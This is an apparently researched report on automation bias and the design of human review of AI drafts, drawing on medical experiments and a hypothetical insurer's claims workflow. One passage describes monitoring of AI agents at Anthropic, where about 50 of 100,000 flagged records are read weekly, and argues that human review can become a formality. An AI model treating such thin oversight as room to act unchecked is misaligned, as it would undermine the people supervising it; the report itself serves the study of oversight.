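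In a 2023 experiment on wrong recommendations, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

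| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm. Nobody read these mammograms without a suggestion, so correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, just as wrong ones lowered those in the second. Experience clearly helped, but the most experienced group still got over half of the misleading cases wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives that group's average experience as more than 15 years.

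A smaller experiment suggests that experience can completely protect reviewers from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3 per cent when they saw the mark. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3 per cent both times. It remains unclear how far experience protects reviewers, because each group supplied only 30 readings per condition and the mammogram experiment had just five very experienced readers.

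An AI system can do as much damage by failing to flag an error. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI system missed, readers found a median of 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with AI. The unaided baseline makes it easier to attribute the 32-point drop to the AI system, but the study had only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors. The result should worry a firm that highlights doubtful fields for its reviewers, because they may look less closely at everything else.

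### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A handler who reads "pay 1,200 euros" before opening the photographs starts from 1,200 and looks for reasons to adjust it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI system. Teaching reviewers to distrust computers would therefore leave part of the problem in place.

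If anchoring were the main cause, people should do better when they give their own answer before seeing the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this by asking 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then edited its answers so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the system's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first and could revise after seeing the system's answer.

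Accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Afterwards, only six people (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed the decline.

In the last block, people who judged before seeing the system's answer were 52 per cent accurate, against 65 per cent for those who saw its answer first, the reverse of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that it helps. Participants' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings can explain the fall in the accuracy of their final answers, and they had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

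The doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the system, so they seem to have treated disagreement as evidence against themselves. That was reasonable given what they had heard about the system. Suppose a doctor is right on 75 per cent of heart sounds, the system is right on 96 per cent, and their errors are independent. The probability that only the system is right is 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24, and the probability that only the doctor is right is 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. When they disagree, the odds are therefore eight to one in favour of the system. Once the system's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, the same calculation gives odds of three to one in favour of the doctor. Apparent bias may therefore be sound reasoning from an outdated accuracy figure.

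The same reviewer can apparently trust a system too much on one case and too little on another. Even while the system was working well, the participants scored 81 per cent on its first ten answers, when accepting all ten would have scored 90. They must have overridden between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught the one wrong answer. The insurer had allowed for wrongful overrides on only 1 per cent of correct drafts. Medical Economics reported in 2026 that about three quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

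Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra hint that something was broken. We therefore can't tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong answers and how much from the mismatched pictures. Few real systems fall from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

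### Watching for rare errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained much of why reviewers miss errors, though she was writing about industrial plants and flight decks. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that could not be automated. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

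Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making an operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can likewise tick a mandatory box beside an AI draft without noticing what the draft says.

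Bainbridge also objects that the operator may not know enough to check the computer's decisions. A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to reject one. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concludes. The operator's skills also fade from lack of use, though a breakdown calls for more skill than normal running.

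Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to office review. Reading and releasing one draft after another is more engaging than watching a dial that never moves. The task is also quite feasible where checking is easier than deciding, as with figures copied from an invoice. The argument applies more strongly to a credit score or a fraud prediction, where the reviewer has no separate way to find the right answer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to a wider habit in the field of treating variation in how people work as a fault to remove. It argues that safety measures succeed only because people adapt them to circumstances nobody foresaw.

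Some recent evidence suggests that skills fade with AI use. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

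Better AI makes the vigilance problem worse because it makes errors rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI system's accuracy. Suppose a new model cuts the insurer's errors from 40 a day to 10, and that handlers, who now rarely find any, catch 40 per cent of them instead of 70. Escaped errors still fall from 12 a day to six, so claimants are better off. But checking every draft still costs 8,000 euros a day, and handlers now catch four errors a day instead of 28. The insurer therefore spends 2,000 euros to catch each error that would have cost it 300.

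Harm can also increase while error rates fall, if volume grows enough. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI makes applications easier to develop, so a review agency receives three times as many. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but it still approves one and a half times as many harmful products as before.

### Fluent text

Readers have long treated clumsy writing as a sign that the author did not understand the subject and that the facts need checking. A language model writes equally smoothly whether its facts are right or wrong, so reviewers lose that warning. Sarah Preum of Dartmouth, whose team analysed more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care clinics, told Patient Care Online that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one" (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026). NEJM Clinician's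 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this danger a "fluency trap".

The idea is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that tests it directly. The closest is a randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. One group received the model's advice unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

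Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice had planted errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among doctors who read the flawed advice.

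In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from believing the AI's errors. The trial can't show whether training helped, because every participant had received it. No group saw the same errors in awkward prose, so fluency is only one possible reason why the doctors believed them.

Fluent text may also hide omissions, since a smooth paragraph has no visible gap where a drug allergy should be. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes up medical consultations, suggests that this makes omissions especially hard to spot. But doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The same paper cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside the note found 50.4 per cent of omissions. The tasks differed, so the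 two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a reviewer who sees only the draft must already know what belongs there to notice an omission.

### Learning the wrong lesson from results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors correct their trust in an AI system once they see how its cases turn out. In the first experiment, 105 doctors each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The doctors saw each patient's result immediately after making their decision.

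The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The right answer was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates, so their rating was almost exactly right for the group they had treated less often.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the right rating was zero. The doctors rated it 67.6 for patients with the favourable label and 47.2 for the rest.

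The likely reason is that the label changed what the doctors could see. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. Vinas and colleagues found that doctors who gave the useless drug more often also rated it more highly, though their design can't prove that one caused the other. The same could happen at an insurer. If an AI system labels some claimants as likely fraudsters, handlers will investigate them more thoroughly and find more fraud among them, even if the label is worthless. The results will then appear to confirm the label until someone investigates the other claimants just as thoroughly.

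The experiment gave doctors less information than a real clinic would. They had no medical histories and weren't told whether the labels had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think it quite possible that doctors would have weighed the results more seriously if the system had been marked "experimental".

### From the laboratory to the office

In these experiments, mistakes harmed no patients, and participants could not examine the patient or phone a colleague. Real reviewers know more and have more to lose, but they also face queues and interruptions. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the replies that AI drafted for them, which does not suggest that they accepted drafts blindly. But we can learn little from this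 figure about how carefully they checked the drafts they did use.

*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent, a far better result than Biro's doctors achieved. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, so it may be easier to spot than a plausible but invented statement.

Most of these participants were doctors, but reviewers in another field had similar trouble. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings. If handlers at the insurer had those rates, and every objection led to an override, review would do more harm than good if fewer than 18.5 per cent of drafts were wrong, even if checking cost nothing. The experts held to their own ratings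 better than the heart-sound participants did, revising 21 per cent when the AI rating was wrong and 17 per cent when it was right.

Researchers plant far more errors in these experiments than current AI systems make. Wrong advice made up 30 per cent of the main mammogram set, 22 per cent of Biro's drafts and half of the cases in Qazi's second group. The total harm in the experiments is therefore a poor guide to the harm in a working office. But frequent errors ought to put people on their guard, so reviewers who meet one error in 100 drafts may well catch a smaller share than the experiments suggest. The age of the models is a smaller concern, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, doctors who also saw accuracy cues scored 7.6 points higher,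 which suggests that the others had missed errors they were able to catch.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from large trials in which people did better with AI than without it. In the Swedish MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

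Reviewers can make these gains and still be poor at detecting AI errors. Suppose that readers find 71 of 100 cancers unaided, and that an AI system flags 90 of the 100. With its help, they find 81 of the flagged cancers but only four of the ten that it missed. Their total rises to 85, but they do much worse than before on the cancers that the system missed. A hospital would be right to adopt the system, but it could not count on its readers to catch the cancers that the system misses.

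Results are less favourable when the AI system gives its conclusion in prose. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez hypothesises that a reader can quickly inspect a spot marked on a mammogram, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. If that is right, reviewing a drafted refusal of a disputed insurance claim is more like checking a written diagnosis than inspecting a marked mammogram.

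## Designing a review that catches errors

Checking all of the hypothetical insurer's 1,000 daily drafts takes 167 hours. That requires 28 people if each spends a more realistic six hours a day on it, or 21 if each spends eight. If the insurer employs only ten reviewers, they have 3.6 minutes for each draft, even if a manager tells them to read carefully.

Reviewers miss 12 of the 40 wrong drafts if they catch 70 per cent, and 28 if haste cuts the detection rate to 30 per cent. No experiment shows how fast the rate falls for insurance claims as review time shrinks, but a formula from search theory gives a rough idea. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, puts the chance of finding an error within V minutes at 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. A detection rate of 70 per cent at ten minutes implies a κ of about 8.3 minutes. At 3.6 minutes, the rate is 35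 per cent and reviewers miss 26 wrong drafts. The formula is optimistic in assuming that anyone who looks long enough finds every error.

The same ten people could catch many more errors by reading only the 200 riskiest drafts, which contain 30 of the errors. They would have 18 minutes for each draft and would miss about three errors. The ten errors in the unread drafts would also escape, for a total of about 13, almost as few as when 28 people read everything. This works only if the insurer can tell which drafts are risky.

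A second check of every draft is likely to catch fewer errors than the reviewers' detection rates suggest, because two people with the same training and the same file tend to miss the same things. If each reviewer independently catches 70 per cent of errors, only 3.6 of the 40 remain after both checks. But suppose that no reviewer can see eight of the 40, perhaps because the draft leaves out a document, and that each catches seven-eighths of the other 32. Each reviewer still has a detection rate of 70 per cent, but 8.5 errors survive both checks.

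### When output outgrows the reviewers

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the shortage. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that human review of generative AI becomes a formality wherever errors cause serious harm and no mechanical test can determine whether an output is correct. The argument has three premises: the law holds people liable and never the AI system, a person can check only so much carefully in a day, and competition keeps pushing output past that limit. If all three hold, an institution can adjust only how much output it accepts.

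*Flow-by-Flow* describes this formally. The load on reviewers is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, whatever the starting point. At 30 per cent growth, doubling the number of reviewers covers 2.6 years of growth. The insurer would need to go from 28 reviewers to just over 100 in five years to keep up.

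The mathematics is sound, but the premise of endless growth fits an insurer badly. *Flow-by-Flow* restricts its argument to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patents. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. An insurer's claims depend mostly on how many policies it has sold and on the weather, and a burst pipe produces one claim however easy the claim is to write.

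But a firm that controls its own volume of work can still produce more than its reviewers can check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records each week of work done by AI agents the company chose to run, and that people read about 50 of those records.

The premise about human limits is partly right. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito adds that assistive software doesn't help, because someone has to verify its output too. But Sánchez reports that in the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44 per cent while the share of cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8 to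 80.5 per cent, with no more false alarms. Still, such a saving happens only once, and if the workload grew by 30 per cent a year, that growth would cancel it in a little over two years.

Naito also suggests that people who read a lot of AI text come to accept its patterns as normal, and so notice less even when they are paying attention. Naito infers this from theories of perception, and the paper includes no long-term study of reviewers to support it.

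### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and colleagues, working with heart sounds, found no benefit from having reviewers commit to their own answer first, which should make them harder to anchor. A trial with a language model was also inconclusive. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group saw a diagnosis from a specially instructed GPT-4 before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group answered with ordinary reference works, pasted their answers into the system, read its opinion and could then revise.

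The AI-first doctors scored 85 per cent, while the AI-second doctors scored 75 per cent unaided and 82 per cent with the AI. Chance could explain the three-point gap between the groups (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), as the trial was designed to detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first doctors were 8.9 points ahead (1.1 to 16).

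Doctors in that study usually gained by deferring to the AI, because the model alone averaged about 87 per cent and the researchers planted no errors. The result therefore doesn't show that reviewers should see the AI's answer first. A study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants did examine wrong advice. Both physicians and laypeople deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because deferring to a system that is usually right raises the average score but makes reviewers less likely to catch its errors.

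Everett and colleagues also found that the model anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3 per cent when it had not. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's view did not reliably prevent this. A firm that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the reviewer's answer out of the prompt.

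Judging first is also expensive. An independent decision takes about 25 euros' worth of a handler's time at the insurer, compared with 8 euros for a check, so the method suits disputed claims better than routine ones.

### Sources, explanations and warnings

Making errors quicker to find costs less. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate keeps checking until another minute costs more than it is likely to save. A more accurate AI therefore shortens the check but doesn't change the rate of escaped errors, until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Easier checking, by contrast, lowers that rate. If a link from each figure to its invoice halved the time the insurer's reviewers need to find an error, ten of them with 3.6 minutes for each draft would miss 17 errors instead of 26. Lijo has not tested these model predictions on people.

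Links to sources don't help reviewers find omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation but has to redo the research to discover a missing case. A checklist can catch predictable omissions, such as a refusal letter that doesn't mention the customer's right of appeal, but not an unusual fact that the system left out of its summary.

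An AI's explanations can make reviewers more accurate or less. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. In the skin-diagnosis study, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and cut it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Explanations seem to help people who know enough to find fault with them, which is a reason not to assign review to the newest staff.

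A warning on a doubtful case requires less work from the reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) randomised 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. All of them worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a percentage and traffic light for the case at hand.

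Three models from different companies produced these ratings by giving confidence scores for the advice. Under the trial's registered design, the light was red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it was 100 per cent. One of the three models was GPT-5.1 itself, so the panel was not fully independent of the adviser.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, doctors scored about 15 points higher on those cases. The score measures the quality of reasoning, not how often doctors caught errors, and the trial can't show which of the two cues helped. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong. Errors would be far less common in a working office, so a larger share of warnings there would be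 false alarms.

### AI checkers and second readers

Several recent tests measure how many errors an AI checker finds by itself. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker that found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes, and also checked for false alarms. When people examined 316 of the checker's flags on published papers, 83 per cent were real mistakes.

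Those papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each, so the checker had plenty to find, but only 4 per cent of the insurer's drafts are wrong. Suppose a checker flags 60 per cent of the wrong drafts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. It flags 24 wrong drafts and 48 correct ones, so two out of three flags are false. Reviewing each flagged draft for ten minutes still takes only 12 hours, a day's work for two people. If they catch 70 per cent of the errors in the flagged drafts, they stop about 17 of the 40 wrong drafts.

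The other eight reviewers could then spend about three minutes on each unflagged draft and, on Lijo's curve, catch another five errors. In total, the reviewers would miss 18 errors, compared with 26 when ten people divide their time equally. The gain would shrink if reviewers took a missing flag as a sign that a draft was safe, as the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment seemed to do.

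*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, also supports keeping some ordinary review. When people checked only the cases the AI flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, depending on how well the AI detected them, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to between 25 and 27. The figures depend on assumed rates, but the reason for the difference is general, since an AI checker never flags a type of error it cannot detect.

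An AI checker can also check too little if it is told the drafter is more reliable than it is. Lijo had one model check AI-drafted briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the checker examined seven fewer figures than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none.

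In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied their template for planning oversight to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other. Giving two human readers different tasks should reduce that risk and make them less likely to miss the same errors. For instance, one might read the customer's file before opening the draft while the other checks the draft's figures.

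### Limits on workload

None of these measures helps much if the firm rewards speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can favour quick acceptance of AI output over critical reading. Lijo's model shows why such targets are tempting. With a κ of five minutes, a reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy tenfold appears on the time sheet to save about 12 minutes a task, but the firm loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors.

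Naito proposes daily caps on cases, a ban on approving cases in batches, and regular changes of task. The patent research makes a cap plausible, since it links less time per case with worse decisions, but Naito reports no trial of any of the three. A cap also requires a rule for the work that exceeds it. If the insurer allows each of ten reviewers 36 drafts a day, it has to decide whether the other 640 wait, go out unchecked or go back to the system. Delays hurt customers, and a legal deadline may rule them out.

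### Measuring a reviewer

A firm can test whether its review process works by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real drafts and counting how many a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50), or 6.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 57 to 83 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves nearly everything, but not a reviewer who catches 35 from one who catches 30. If a manager ranks staff on such figures, the order will mostly reflect chance. Narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 320 seeded errors, which is more realistic for a team than for one person.

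Planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI system makes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers generally caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. One system caught 53 per cent of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9 per cent of planted citation errors. Human reviewers may be just as uneven, so an insurer that plants only wrong totals will learn little about whether its reviewers notice missing documents. It should base its planted errors on those found in past audits and record the detection rate for each type.

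Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. A reviewer who reads 36 drafts a day encounters one or two real errors. Two seeds a day would supply 50 in five weeks, but would also more than double the number of errors the reviewer sees. The firm must also make sure it removes every seed before a letter goes out.

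The test should also include correct drafts, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which performance depends on both catching real problems and leaving sound output alone.

Many firms count overrides instead, because the software already records them, but the count is a poor measure of quality. Suppose two handlers each review 1,000 drafts, of which 40 are wrong, and each overrides 40 drafts. The first corrects 28 errors and spoils 12 correct drafts, while the second corrects 12 and spoils 28. Both have an override rate of 4 per cent, but the first has a detection rate of 70 per cent and the second 30 per cent.

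Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. Overrides may fall because the AI has improved or because reviewers have stopped reading, and Naito warns that an organisation which counts only detected errors can look safer as its reviewers get worse. A manager can still learn something from an extreme rate. If 4 per cent of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of them has about a 1 in 300 chance of going through 200 drafts without an override. If that happens, someone should find out whether the drafts have improved or the reviewer has stopped reading.

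A firm can judge the whole arrangement by auditing finished work. Lijo recommends comparing work done with and without AI, using auditors who don't know which is which, and recording both the time saved and the extra errors that go uncaught. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix on average.

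### Keeping the skill to review

A reviewer who no longer does the work may slowly lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence is the Polish study in which endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in fewer patients after their clinics introduced AI than before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms of the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

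A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
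|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients they kept almost none of the gain. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed. The trial is evidence against a complete collapse of skill, but it can't exclude a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Most of the doctors also did only 100 to 300 examinations with AI, far fewer than they would do in years of daily use.

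Evidence from longer use is thinner. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks when they lost it. Lenharo also reports an Anthropic experiment with 52 software engineers. Those who used an AI assistant for a coding task scored 50 per cent on a later quiz about it, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The experiment concerns learning a skill rather than losing one, but a firm's future reviewers need to learn to find errors.

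Practice without AI is the obvious way to protect reviewers' skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. Weaker solvers may have asked more, so this is suggestive at best, and nobody knows how much practice a claims handler needs. If each of the insurer's ten reviewers settled two claims a day without AI, the extra cost would be about 440 euros a day in total, based on the earlier figures. The insurer would also get a steady supply of human decisions to compare with the system's.

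## Writing down what the reviewer answers for

Even a well-designed review lets some errors through, and the firm then has to decide who answers for them. A signature isn't enough to decide this, because it proves only that a handler released a letter. It doesn't show what the handler could see, how much time they had, or what consequences they would have faced for refusing to sign.

### When it is fair to hold a reviewer answerable

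Blaming a reviewer for a missed error is fair if they could see the evidence of it, were competent to judge that evidence, had time to do so, and could have said no without penalty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) draws a similar list from philosophy and links it to moral responsibility, arguing that people oversee a system effectively only if they have "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access is enough understanding of the situation to know when to change it. Self-control includes staying attentive, which exhaustion can prevent. Fitting intentions means being willing to make the effort. A reviewer who lacks any of the first three has an excuse, but one who was merely unwilling to make the effort deserves the blame.

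In common practice, reviewers often lack the evidence they need to find errors. If a reviewer sees only a draft and a summary written by the same AI system, they won't see a document that both leave out. A firm investigating an error can ask whether a careful colleague would have found it using only what was on the reviewer's screen.

A competent reviewer can judge the claim, and training in AI does not teach that skill. It may not even stop people from relying on AI too much. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of clinical decision software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the software too much, while novices and experts trusted it more appropriately. If the output is a fraud score that even an expert can't check independently, the reviewer can fairly answer for whether the inputs were correct, but not for the score.

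Time is easier to assess because a firm can calculate it. On the earlier estimate, the imaginary insurer's ten hurried reviewers miss 14 more errors a day than they would if they had the full ten minutes for each draft. A staffing decision causes those 14 extra misses, and the manager who made it should answer for them.

Nearly every reviewer has a formal right to say no, but that right may be of little use. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with a choice, but having six options instead of two made no significant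 difference.

All the participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that they saw this as a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A handler who must either release a letter or leave the claim stuck in a queue is in much the same position. The experiment measured how responsible novices felt, not how responsible they were. It also found a trade-off, because the participants with a single option made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies. A firm may therefore get better results by removing the reviewer's choice, but it should then stop treating the reviewer as the person who decided.

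### Whether being answerable makes people careful

The case for a personal duty rests largely on flight-simulation experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to act. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

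In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability reduces such errors. RAND recounts that it did when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both concern the quality of the work, so the result doesn't support holding reviewers accountable for speed.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time to try to identify targets in simulated combat. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

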